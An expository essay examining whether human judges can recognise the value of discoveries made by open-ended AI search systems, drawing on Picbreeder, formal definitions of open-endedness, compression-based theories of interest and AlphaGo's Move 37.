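# Can people recognize the value of machine discoveries they do not understand?

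## Human judges in open-ended search and the case against relying on them

An open-ended system is a process that keeps producing new and interesting things. Biological evolution is the standard example, and human science and technology work in much the same way. Researchers in artificial life took up the idea in the 1990s, and machine-learning researchers have since tried to build such processes in software. Most search programs stop once they find the best answer to a fixed question, but an open-ended system has no final answer to reach. It accumulates artifacts, such as designs, game strategies, proofs, hypotheses or pictures, and makes new ones by varying and combining those it has. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) formally defined open-endedness relative to whoever observes the system, and argued that any AI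 able to outdo people across a wide range of tasks would have to be open-ended.

An open-ended search system produces far more variants than it can follow up, so a formula, another AI model or a human arbiter has to choose which ones it keeps and builds on. With a human arbiter, the program generates variants, the person selects some, and the program varies those to make the next round. Plant and animal breeders work the same way. Richard Dawkins brought the method to computers in 1986 with Biomorphs, a program for breeding simple figures on a screen, and researchers now call it interactive evolution. According to Lehman and Miikkulainen, the method is appealing because people may be able to evaluate a quality that no machine can detect and nobody can rigorously define. However, people get bored, and a single user usually gives up after 10 to 20 rounds.

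### Picbreeder

The best-studied case of people judging the results of an open-ended search is Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures that the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley's group at the University of Central Florida opened in August 2007. Secretan, Beato and colleagues described how it worked in *Picbreeder* (2011). A small network of mathematical functions generates each picture. The network takes the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre of the image, and it returns the point's colour and brightness, so a small change to the network can reshape the whole picture. The visitor sees 15 pictures and clicks on one or more that appeal. The program then mutates their networks or combines them, and fills the screen with the offspring. When a picture seems good enough, the visitor publishes it.

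Other visitors could then start from the published picture instead of from scratch, which the designers called branching. This avoided the boredom problem, because each person could add a few rounds to the work of strangers. By August 2010 the site held over 7,500 published pictures, and 88% of them branched from an earlier one. The average picture took about 151 generations of breeding, about 20 of them by its last breeder.

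Human selection accounts for most of what is remarkable in the pictures. When Secretan and colleagues bred them by choosing at random in every round, they got bands, blobs and symmetrical swirls that resembled nothing familiar. Visitors who made their own selections in the same program found pictures of butterflies, penguins, a skull and the planet Jupiter.

They also found a car, and Stanley describes first-hand how it happened in *The Picbreeder Experiment*. He was not looking for a car and did not expect that the program could make one. Another user had bred a picture that resembled an alien face, and Stanley branched from it because he wanted more alien faces. As he went on selecting, the round eyes happened to move lower and began to look like wheels. He changed course and eventually bred what Quanta Magazine (2019) called "a spiffy-looking sports car". At least two people had to judge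 the alien worth keeping before the car could exist, and neither had a car in mind. Stanley concluded that he could find the car only by not looking for it, since nobody searching for cars would have selected an alien.

Woolley and Stanley (2011) later tested that conclusion in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They took six pictures that Picbreeder users had already found and set them as targets for the same software. A formula replaced the human chooser and selected the variants that looked most like the target. Each target got 20 attempts of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation instead of 15. One target was a skull, which had originally taken 74 generations, by way of shapes resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. None of the 20 automated attempts reached it. Only one attempt reproduced an eye that a user had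 bred in 12 generations, and it took 4,840. Woolley and Stanley argued that a formula better at comparing pictures would have done worse, because it would have penalized the crescent and the dish more heavily for not looking like a skull.

The contest was not quite even, because nobody had asked the original users for a skull, and any of thousands of other pictures would have pleased them as much. People who came to the site wanting one particular image also often found it frustrating. So the experiment compares choosing images for their resemblance to a goal with choosing them for their immediate appeal. It doesn't show whether a machine could choose by appeal as well as a person does.

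The visitors were also not especially good at recognizing which pictures would lead to successful ones. Secretan and colleagues counted how many offspring of each picture ended up in the site's top-rated category. Top-rated pictures averaged 0.37 such offspring, against 0.09 for pictures in general, so popularity was somewhat predictive. But most top-rated pictures came from parents outside that category. The designers therefore kept every published picture available and showed eight random ones on the front page at each visit, so that neglected pictures had a chance of being noticed.

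All this shows that a human judge can steer a search well without foreseeing where it leads, but it shows much less about whether the judge needs to understand what the search finds. Secretan and colleagues chose pictures because they are easy to appreciate. Anyone can see that a blob looks like a face, and at every step toward the car, the person choosing liked something they could understand.

### Why researchers want people to choose

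Software could in principle do the selecting faster than people and without getting bored, but it lacks a reliable measure of interestingness, meaning whether an artifact is worth keeping, studying or building on, as distinct from whether it is correct. Novelty alone is a poor substitute. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a robot that learns to rearrange silverware into one slightly new configuration after another. Each arrangement is new and learnable, but the robot could continue forever without learning anything worthwhile. Hand-written formulas for novelty or diversity have the same problem, because a system that optimizes the formula finds trivial ways to score well.

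Recent work has narrowed the problem without removing it. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) examined Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in which a computer has checked every proof. He tried to predict which theorems mathematicians single out by marking them as main results, listing them or giving them names. Given pairs of one singled-out theorem and one ordinary one, guessing would rank the singled-out theorem higher half the time. The best single measure he reported, the height of the stack of earlier results beneath a theorem, did so in 71 to 73% of pairs. A weighted combination of many features reached 78 to 83%, and adding a language model's opinion raised that to between 81 and 87%. But Gangloff fitted the weights to choices that people had already made, so the method partially imitates human judges on mathematics that humans already understood.

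Machine taste is still unreliable on tasks without such a record to copy. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents the research questions of three recent machine-learning papers and withheld the findings. The agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, several times more than two rival systems did, but they also put considerable effort into directions that human researchers consider uninteresting or unpromising.

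*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and had models that can interpret images make the choices instead of people, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. On their own, the models published dozens of trivial variations on the same fox or fishbone. Giving them 1,000 different personalities raised the variety of subjects to the human level, or slightly above it, by the researchers' measure. But 10 to 20% of those pictures were dense, noisy patterns that nobody could interpret, which the measure had counted as variety. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this weakness does not simply fade as models improve.

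People also want to choose because they want a say in where the system goes. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a field as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, an undirected system may get lost among obscure theorems and useless molecules. It may also produce something dangerous. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether anyone can predictably control a process meant to surprise. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) treats human involvement as central to the answer, since people define what counts as safe or desirable and can exercise control by, for example, filtering which artifacts the system passes on to its next round. People can therefore use the same filter to apply their taste and to oversee the system.

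### The limit argument

The case against human arbiters is that this same filter would limit the system to the human level. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), made this argument in a 2025 essay, excerpted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They wrote that rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action before seeing its results usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the trained system cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. They recommended rewards that come from the environment instead.

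Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argued that a truly open-ended system cannot rely on human filtering at all. They reasoned that what helps a person learn may not help a machine, and that the most promising areas may be ones human intuition has not explored. They raised the same doubt about using language models in place of human judges, since a model trained on human writing may be no better at judging discoveries in those areas.

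Hughes and colleagues raised a similar worry while arguing for human guidance. They wrote that people need to understand the significance of an open-ended system's artifacts at least partly in order to direct it, and that this becomes harder as the artifacts grow more complex. If people lose that understanding altogether, the system is no longer open-ended from their point of view, because they can no longer learn from what it makes.

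Together these passages suggest an argument with three premises, the *limit argument*:

(1) The system keeps and builds on only those artifacts that people judge interesting.

(2) People can judge interesting only what they at least partly understand.

(3) Beyond some point, superhuman discoveries are ones that people cannot understand.

Therefore the system stops at that point.

Here, "stops" means that the search would keep returning to territory people already understand. The program would still generate variants, and some might be superb, but the arbiters would select none of the superb ones, so nothing would descend from them. In Picbreeder, this would be like nobody clicking on the alien face, so that the car never evolves from it.

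The premises also differ in kind. Premise (1) describes a design, and engineers could choose another. Premise (2) is about human judgement. Premise (3) is about the discoveries themselves, and the argument requires that people cannot follow them even after seeing them. A discovery may be superhuman, in the sense that no person would have made it, and still be one that people can follow once they see it.

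### What can go wrong, and what there is to recognize

When a system run by human judges loses a valuable artifact, its records may show only that nobody kept it. There are at least three possible explanations. Someone may have looked at the artifact and rejected it, which is the clearest case of a false rejection. It's also possible that nobody looked at it, or that someone did but couldn't tell whether it was any good.

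Visitors to Picbreeder constantly rejected pictures outright, passing over 14 each time they clicked on one. Inattention was common too. The median published picture received a single rating, and nobody ever branched from it. Visitors were rarely unable to assess what they saw, because everyone can look at a picture, but a visitor shown 15 proofs in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics would normally be unable to assess them. A second judge with different tastes may choose what the first one rejected, and better sorting may help people find what nobody noticed, which is why Hughes and colleagues want open-ended systems to bring unexpected artifacts to people's attention. Neither measure helps much when no available judge can assess the artifact.

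Critics of human oversight often conflate these. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, for instance, groups two limits on oversight: scale and the difficulty of evaluating complex artifacts. Scale is a problem of attention, which more reviewers would ease. Only the difficulty of evaluation falls under premises (2) and (3). A story about experts who dismissed a good idea therefore does not support the limit argument by itself, since the experts may have understood the idea and disliked it.

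A competent judge can also miss value in a subtler way, which Cao and Yang (2026) call the verifier gap in *Beyond Fixed Representations*. Some results are slow to test but have a clear standard of success from the start, such as a drug candidate that needs years of trials. With a new concept such as entropy or the gene, the problems that would show its worth may not exist until people begin to use it. A judge could fully understand the definition on the first day and still have no way to see what the concept was for. Cao and Yang are writing about automated evaluators, but their argument does not depend on the evaluator being a machine.

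A judge can also succeed in more than one way, by recognizing that a result is correct, that it matters, or why it holds. The first two differ in Mathlib, where a computer has certified every theorem but contributors single out only 3,205 as main results. Du and Chung give an example of correctness without insight. A complete list of the weights and computations in part of a neural network accurately describes what that part does, but researchers value it far less than an explanation of how the part does it.

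Premise (2) does not specify which of these a person must grasp to "partly understand" an artifact. A mathematician might learn that a computer has verified a proof of a conjecture she has worked on for twenty years. She knows what the theorem states, has good reason to believe it, and can name a dozen results that now follow, but she cannot read a page of the proof. If that counts as partial understanding, premise (2) is easy to accept, but premise (3) then requires discoveries that people could not understand even this well. If partial understanding requires some idea of why the theorem is true, discoveries that people cannot partly understand are much easier to find, but premise (2) then implies that the mathematician cannot judge her own conjecture interesting.

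## What makes a discovery new and learnable for a given observer

The mathematician with a verified but unreadable proof knows something about it, but premise (2) of the limit argument doesn't settle whether she knows enough. Hughes and colleagues proposed a formal definition of open-endedness that gives a more exact standard, which is whether studying a system's earlier artifacts improves an observer's predictions of its later ones.

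### Novelty and learnability

In the definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts. After seeing the first t, an observer predicts a later one, artifact number T, and a loss ℓ(t,T) measures how wrong the prediction is. For example, ℓ(9,20) is the observer's error in predicting the twentieth artifact after seeing the first nine. Since the system may involve chance, the definition uses the expected loss, E[ℓ(t,T)], which one could estimate by averaging the loss over many identical copies of the system.

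The system shows *novelty* under this condition:

For every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)].

The observer's knowledge stays fixed at time t. For every artifact produced after t, a less predictable one comes later, though easily predicted artifacts may appear in between.

The system shows *learnability* under a second condition:

For every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)].

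The second condition requires that, for the same artifact, an observer who has seen more of the past predicts it better. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it meets both conditions.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who follows a research laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder still, and modern particle physics far out of reach, so these discoveries are novel to the student. They are also learnable, because each paper the student reads makes the next one less mysterious. This is part of the reason papers cite earlier work.

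A television that shows random static fails the test, although nobody can predict its next picture. The observer gradually learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely. After that, the thousandth picture is on average no harder to predict than the tenth, so the static is no longer novel. If a remote control keeps switching the television to some new and arbitrary kind of noise, each switch can surprise the observer. But the earlier channels contain no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't help the observer predict it, and the sequence isn't learnable.

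Hughes and colleagues also restate the definition in terms of compression, and conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of binary digits, using whatever patterns the earlier artifacts revealed, and the length of the string replaces the loss. Someone who has noticed that aircraft are symmetrical, for instance, needs to describe only one wing. Let L(t,T) be the length of the code for artifact T after the observer has seen t artifacts. Novelty requires an open-ended system to keep making artifacts that take longer to describe, so that for every T there is a later T′ with L(t,T′) > L(t,T). Learnability requires the observer to keep finding patterns that shorten the descriptions, so that L(t′,T) < L(t,T) whenever t′ is later than t.

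### Where interestingness comes in

Hughes and colleagues represent interestingness through the observer's choice of loss, which determines which errors count, rather than through either condition. The student in their example ignores a paper's font and pays close attention to a new method that outperforms earlier ones. An observer who cared only about typography would use a different loss and might find the same papers completely predictable. The only restriction is that observers must fix the loss before they know anything about the system. Otherwise they could discard its artifacts, invent their own, and declare the system open-ended based on those.

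The definition therefore takes the observer's concerns as given and doesn't explain why some things are worth caring about. Two people with different concerns can disagree about the same system without either being mistaken. Gangloff has some evidence on how much mathematicians actually differ. He used theorems' features to predict which ones people mark, list or name in Mathlib. One set of weights shared across these practices kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal achieved by fitting weights to each practice separately. Giving algebra, probability and other subfields their own weights did not improve the predictions. Individual research-paper authors did have stable tastes of their own, but these were small compared with what they shared. Gangloff studied choices, not prediction errors, so this is only indirect evidence about the loss. Still, it makes it reasonable to speak of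 "a human observer" of mathematics, at least for the kind of mathematics that people already write.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer's loss is the distance between the last artifact seen, at position t, and the one to predict, at position T, so that ℓ(t,T) = T − t. Moving the target one place later adds 1 to the loss, so there is always a less predictable artifact to come. Seeing one more artifact subtracts 1, so a longer history always improves prediction. Both conditions hold, so the system is open-ended for this observer.

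Now suppose a second observer can learn from only the first 10 artifacts. The loss becomes ℓ(t,T) = T − min(t,10), where min(t,10) is the smaller of t and 10.

| Artifacts seen (t) | Unlimited observer: loss on artifact 20 | Limited observer: loss on artifact 20 | Limited observer: loss on artifact 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 9 | 11 | 11 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 11 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
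| 15 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The two observers do equally well up to the tenth artifact. Seeing the eleventh reduces the first observer's loss on artifact 20 from 10 to 9, but the second, limited observer's loss stays at 10 no matter how many more artifacts it sees. The artifacts are therefore no longer learnable for the limited observer, but they are still novel, because it finds artifact 30 harder than artifact 20 and would find artifact 40 harder still.

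Hughes and colleagues call a system infinitely open-ended for an observer if it stays open-ended on any timescale, and finitely open-ended if it stays so only up to some horizon. In the example, the system is infinitely open-ended for the first observer but only finitely open-ended for the second. For the second observer, both conditions hold up to the eleventh artifact. Learnability first fails at the twelfth, which the observer predicts no better after seeing eleven artifacts than after seeing ten.

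A system can also reach its horizon by running out of new things to make. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an AI agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its designers could vary the tasks in 25 billion ways, and people watching the agent would have seen it acquire one unexpected skill after another. But novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the range of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network were both limited. A more capable observer would not have changed this. The limit argument concerns the opposite case, in which the system still produces new things but the observer can no longer learn from them.

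### Mice, engineers and Go players

The paper uses a system that designs aircraft to illustrate how novelty and learnability depend on the observer. A mouse might find the designs new but could not grasp their principles. An aerospace engineering student finds them new and can learn from them. A superintelligent alien who knows far more about flight could analyse every design without finding anything new. The system is therefore open-ended only for the student.

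Their second case is AlphaZero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. The artifacts are its successive versions during training. According to Hughes and colleagues, an average player finds these versions novel earlier in training than an expert does. Eventually the versions also stop being learnable for the average player, who can't work out how to improve by studying such an unusual style. Experts fared better, and some learned from Go programs. An imaginary oracle who already knew the perfect strategy would not find any version novel.

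The case also shows that novelty and learnability depend on the loss. Hughes and colleagues judge the average player's learning by whether the player's own game improves. If the loss instead measured only how well the player predicts who will win a match against AlphaZero, the player would predict every result correctly after a few defeats, and the results would no longer be novel. The same program may therefore fail to be either learnable or novel for the same person, depending on what that person is trying to learn.

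Memory can also limit learning. In a third case, someone reads Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty. For a long time both conditions hold, because some later articles are more surprising and earlier ones help explain them. Eventually the reader's memory fills up, and new articles begin to displace old ones. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder to follow, so a longer history no longer helps. An AI with a larger memory might keep learning past that point. In a narrow field such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader could instead understand every article and find nothing new in further reading.

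From cases like these, Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system stays open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers. They also postulate that people will find a superhuman intelligence interesting "only as far as humans can learn to understand it". The Go player and the reader plausibly illustrate this, but the paper reports no experiment in which a person's learning from a machine levelled off.

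### A limit by definition and a limit in fact

Part of that conclusion follows from the definition alone. If "open-ended for humans" includes "learnable by humans", then a system that people can no longer learn from is not open-ended for humans, whatever it produces. The same is true for the mouse, yet aircraft kept improving beyond what mice can understand. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) adopt the definition in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* and acknowledge that it makes open-endedness partly subjective and excludes systems whose output is unintelligible.

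Another gap between the definition and the limit argument is the observer's role. Hughes and colleagues require that the observer in the definition cannot intervene, so the system carries on when the observer stops learning. In the table, for example, artifact 30 arrives whether or not anyone can make sense of it. Only the limits of a human arbiter, who decides what the system builds on, can hold the system back. To conclude that the search stops when people stop learning, the limit argument needs premise (1) and the further premise that people cannot judge what they cannot learn from.

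Whether real systems and real people reach such a point is an empirical question. The observer in the example had a fixed capacity of 10, but human capacity is not fixed. If a better notation or a good teacher raised the observer's capacity to 20, the eleventh artifact would again reduce the loss on artifact 20 from 10 to 9. Hughes and colleagues say that human technology has remained open-ended because people can compress what they know into a form that their collective memory can hold. An arbiter can also be a whole profession, whose members each remember a different part.

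Failing the formal test may also mean little. Learnability requires the loss to fall with every addition to the history, so one uninformative artifact violates it. Hughes and colleagues call this "rather strict" and suggest a weaker version, which requires only that the probability of a longer history failing to help stays below some small number δ. A research student who reads one useless paper fails the strict test but might pass the weaker one. The limited observer fails both after the tenth artifact because no later one ever helps, and this permanent plateau is what matters for the limit argument.

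Researchers could look for a plateau directly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a way to test whether a person has grasped a concept that only a machine had, such as a pattern that a superhuman chess program recognizes. The machine gives examples and sets quizzes. The person then predicts whether the concept applies to new board positions, and the researchers compare these predictions with the machine's answers. If accuracy rises with more teaching, the concept is learnable for that person. If it stays near chance through many lessons and several teaching methods, that is some evidence of a limit, though a better teacher might still succeed.

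Even a confirmed plateau would not show whether anything valuable lies beyond it, because an artifact may be full of structure that a given observer cannot learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a small secret key into a long string of digits. Anyone with the key can reproduce the string. Without the key, no observer with realistic computing time can distinguish the string from coin tosses, assuming that such generators exist, as cryptographers believe. A person who sees only noise in a machine's output therefore can't infer that it contains nothing else.

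Finzi and colleagues also discuss the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by running the rules, but a limited one is better off learning about the shapes that emerge, which move and collide in regular ways. In doing so, it may learn more structure than the rules themselves contain. People might similarly learn useful regularities about a machine's discoveries without being able to retrace how it made them.

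Conversely, a discovery can be novel and learnable without being valuable, as the silverware robot in *OMNI* suggested. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise this objection to Hughes and colleagues in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, pointing out that a system could keep producing novel and learnable strategies without acquiring any information that improves its performance. Their alternative counts only useful information. They define the *bit-equivalent* of a reward as the least information about the environment that a learner needs to choose an action that earns that reward on average. They call an environment open-ended if some learner can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

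A learner playing a slot machine with eight levers could record each lever's average payout to ever more decimal places, and so gather information forever. But the useful information can never exceed three bits, because three bits are enough to identify any one of the eight levers. Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch changes the reward by an unknown amount, and most reduce it, so the learner can always earn more by finding out about more switches. They prove that this environment is open-ended in their sense and that most standard ones are not.

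So far Zhu and Van Roy's definition covers only simple problems of this type, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. It also requires someone to define the reward in advance. Nobody can do that in a field like pure mathematics, which is one reason for having people choose. Their method therefore separates value from learnability, but an arbiter can't use it to determine which theorems have value.

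### Interest as compression progress

The definition allows nonhuman observers, and a system can even be its own observer, as when a Go program learns from the surprises in its own games. A machine and a person might therefore both apply the definition correctly but select different artifacts to keep. Herrmann and Schmidhuber, who reject human filtering for truly open-ended systems, make this argument based on a theory of interest that Schmidhuber has developed since 1990.

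*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an observer that stores what it has experienced and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Data are beautiful to the observer to the extent that their description is already short, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. Suppose a record of observations takes 1,000 bits to describe on Monday, 700 on Tuesday and 700 on Wednesday. The record is interesting on Tuesday, when the observer saves 300 bits. On Wednesday it is no longer interesting, though it is still as beautiful as on Tuesday.

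On this account, data is interesting when it has patterns that the observer has not yet found but can find. A dark room is boring because it is completely predictable from the start, and a screen full of static is boring because it never becomes more predictable. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large reduction in description length. For example, Newton's law of gravity is short to write down, and it shortens the description of every falling apple anyone has observed.

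Schmidhuber's theory resembles the compression version of open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues ask whether a longer history shortens the description of a future artifact, and Schmidhuber asks whether the observer has just found a shorter description of the data it already has. In both cases, interest depends on the learner as much as on the object. Schmidhuber adds that observers lose interest when a pattern would take more effort to find than patterns elsewhere. A valuable machine discovery could therefore bore a person simply because other things are easier to learn from.

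Herrmann and Schmidhuber turn this into a rule for deciding what to study next. They argue that past progress is the wrong measure because a learner knows how much it gained from an object only after studying it. They redefine an object as interesting to the extent that the learner can expect *future* progress from it. They then ask what the learner can infer about future progress from its past progress.

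In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's model, a learner tries increasingly complex explanations of a string of binary digits. Usually, each bit added to the explanation saves only one bit in describing what remains unexplained, so nothing is gained. Occasionally, a more complex explanation shortens the combined length of the two, which is a breakthrough. They prove that once the learner has added s bits of complexity since the last breakthrough, the probability of any further breakthrough is roughly 2⁻ˢ, apart from a correction that depends on the length of the string. Each further bit without success therefore roughly halves that probability. The result holds under two of the three assumptions they considered about which strings are common. Under the third, which strongly favours strings that a computer can produce quickly, the chance of further progress is close to zero from the start. They also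 ran every short program in three simple computing systems, up to 2.3 billion programs in one of them, and again found that the average progress still to come shrank as the time since the last progress grew.

The best guide to whether a learner should continue is therefore how recently it made progress, and this rule can lead two learners to opposite decisions about the same object. Suppose a mathematician has made no progress on a line of work for ten years, while a machine made some last week. By this rule, the mathematician should drop it and the machine should continue. If the mathematician decides for both, the system drops the work, which may be a false rejection even though she judged her own prospects correctly.

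However, the proofs and experiments involve no human learners, so they don't show that people and machines diverge in this way. Herrmann and Schmidhuber base that claim on the general observation that people and current AI systems learn by different means and start from different knowledge. They also concede that human and artificial general intelligences might eventually share an idea of what is interesting.

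There are reasons to expect some overlap in mathematics. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, point out how quickly provable statements multiply. Joining every pair of 10 statements with "and", then repeating the process with the results, gives roughly 10³² statements after five rounds, almost all of them worthless. No machine could examine more than a tiny fraction of what is provable, so machines, like people, have to be selective. Barkeshli and colleagues expect that people will always have unexplored directions to pursue alongside AI. But machines could be just as selective as people and still prefer different mathematics, such as theories whose patterns are visible only to someone who can keep a million definitions in mind.

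Some evidence suggests that human taste partly follows properties of the mathematics itself. *Compression is all you need* (2026) proposes two measures that a machine could compute without asking anyone. The first, "taste", is high where definitions greatly shorten what mathematicians have to write, and it picks out the regions that the paper identifies with human mathematics. The second, "interest", is high for theorems with short statements and long proofs, but it is also high for members of endless families of nearly identical theorems, which are only curiosities.

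Gangloff's results support the same conclusion. He studied Mathlib and two other libraries of computer-checked proofs, which different communities built on different logical systems. In all three, a theorem was more likely to appear on a list of notable results if its proof was long compared with its statement and rested on a long chain of earlier results. All three communities are human, though, so their agreement may reflect a shared mathematical education. Gangloff also used a language model as a judge, but he asked it how significant working mathematicians would consider each result, so its answers measure how well it can imitate human interest. To find out whether different theorems are interesting for the model, one would have to compare the theorems that mathematicians single out with the ones that most improve the model's later work.

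## Move 37, and what Go and chess players learned from machines

In the board game Go, a machine and human experts once disagreed about a move in front of a worldwide audience, and the game was decided within hours. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four of them. Its 37th move in the second game is now the usual example of a machine discovery that no person would have made. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, cite it as a prominent case of knowledge that only a machine had. The experts who were watching did not see the point of the move at first, but whether it is good evidence for the limit argument depends on what they actually thought, and retellings disagree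 about that.

### The move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and can capture the other's stones by surrounding them completely. Players describe a stone's position by counting lines inward from the nearest edge. Stones on the third line help secure territory along the edge, while stones on the fourth give up some of that security for influence over the centre.

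In the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo played Black. Lee had a white stone on the fourth line, in an area where little seemed to be going on, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Google AI Computer Takes Second Game From Human Champion* (2016). AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above it, on the fifth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the enemy stone toward the edge. The opponent usually extends along the edge underneath, gaining territory there while the attacker builds a wall of stones facing the centre.

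Against a stone on the third line, this is a common and reasonable trade. Each stone the opponent adds there has two intersections between it and the edge, so it gains about two points. On the fourth line each stone gains about three, which teachers considered too much to give away. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* quotes Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, as saying that the move "goes against all conventional teaching".

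Nearly every account adds that the move had a one in ten thousand chance. In the documentary *AlphaGo* (2017, transcribed by Coconote), a member of the team recalls checking the program's calculation and finding that this was the probability that a human would play the move. The figure came from AlphaGo's policy network, which DeepMind had trained on games between strong human players to estimate how likely such a player was to make each possible move. AlphaGo's search began with the moves that this network rated as likely, followed them many moves ahead, and used a second network to estimate the chance of winning from the resulting positions.

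So the figure is a program's estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, not a count from 10,000 similar positions, and it doesn't measure whether the move was good. Most moves that a strong player would almost never make are terrible, and, as DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis pointed out, anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random. In a post just after the match, Google gave the same one in ten thousand for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which professionals called "God's Touch". AlphaGo made a mistake on its next turn and went on to lose the game.

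### What the experts said

Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, and Chris Garlock of the American Go E-Journal commentated on the English-language broadcast. In the film, one of them calls the move very surprising and someone says, "I thought it was a mistake," but the transcript doesn't name the speakers. The clearest attribution from the time is in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay by someone who watched the game live. It reports that Redmond thought the move had been transmitted incorrectly. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and Inverse's review of the film also reported that the announcers suspected him of an error.

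A commentator who thinks that Huang put the stone in the wrong place has not yet judged AlphaGo's idea, because he doesn't believe that AlphaGo had it. This distinction between a misplaced stone and a bad move is less clear in later accounts. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, wrote only that professional commentators initially thought the move was a mistake, which most readers will take to mean a bad move.

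Some accounts also make Lee's reaction more dramatic than it was. Spokane Public Radio quoted a Korea Herald report that the move made him leave his seat, probably to pull himself together. But in the film, Lee has already gone out to smoke when AlphaGo plays the move, and he sees it only when he returns. Better evidence of his shock is that he thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, when one or two would have been normal.

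Once the commentators accepted that the move was real, they were puzzled but did not dismiss it. In the film's extracts from the broadcast, a commentator calls it exciting and original, and someone admits they don't know whether it is good or bad. The harshest judgement in the film comes from a player who says people never play such a move because "It's just bad. We don't know why." The player had a rule against the move but could not explain why it would fail.

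Other reactions may have been harsher. In the Go forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* that day, Shenoute mentioned seeing comments that Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, and others had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and rated it well below top professional level. But Shenoute was repeating a rumour and asked whether this was the same move.

Opinion had turned by the end of the day. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a running report on the match, quotes Redmond praising "a beautiful, innovative game" and especially its beautiful opening. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a post by a developer of Go software, already explained the move's purpose. AlphaGo had earlier made a forcing move that professionals usually save for much later, and Kierulf credited the "creative shoulder hit" with making the whole sequence work. He added that AlphaGo even ended up with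 10 points of territory in the area. By the time Chris Maddison, a contributor to AlphaGo, was interviewed for the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Fan Hui had called the move strange but beautiful.

Move 37 is therefore a poor example for premise (3) of the limit argument. It was superhuman in the sense that hardly anyone would have played it, but people could follow it within a day. It also wasn't a clear case of false rejection. The best-placed observers could not assess it for a few minutes, and most of them knew that they couldn't.

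### How good it was

Hassabis calls the move decisive and writes that the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Those who reported on the game at the time were less sure what had decided it. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional commentating on the match, thought that Lee lost because of mistakes he made after his main thinking time ran out. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reports that AlphaGo was only a few points ahead when Lee resigned, though Lee said that it had played a near-perfect game and that he had never felt he was leading. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that professionals could not tell who was ahead when AlphaGo's own estimate already favoured a win. Maddison remarked that it is generally hard to say which moves in Go are decisive.

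AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a newer, stronger Go program that is free and plays far better than any human. KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere first and then played the same shoulder hit. This supports AlphaGo's idea but suggests the move came slightly early. The confirmation isn't entirely independent, because KataGo also learned by playing against itself and may share AlphaGo's blind spots.

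### If someone had had to approve it

The commentators' confusion had no effect on the game. Huang put the stone where the program chose, Lee had to respond to it, and the rules determined who won. Premise (1) was false of AlphaGo, since it played its moves whether or not anyone found them interesting. Few fields outside games have such a quick and final test.

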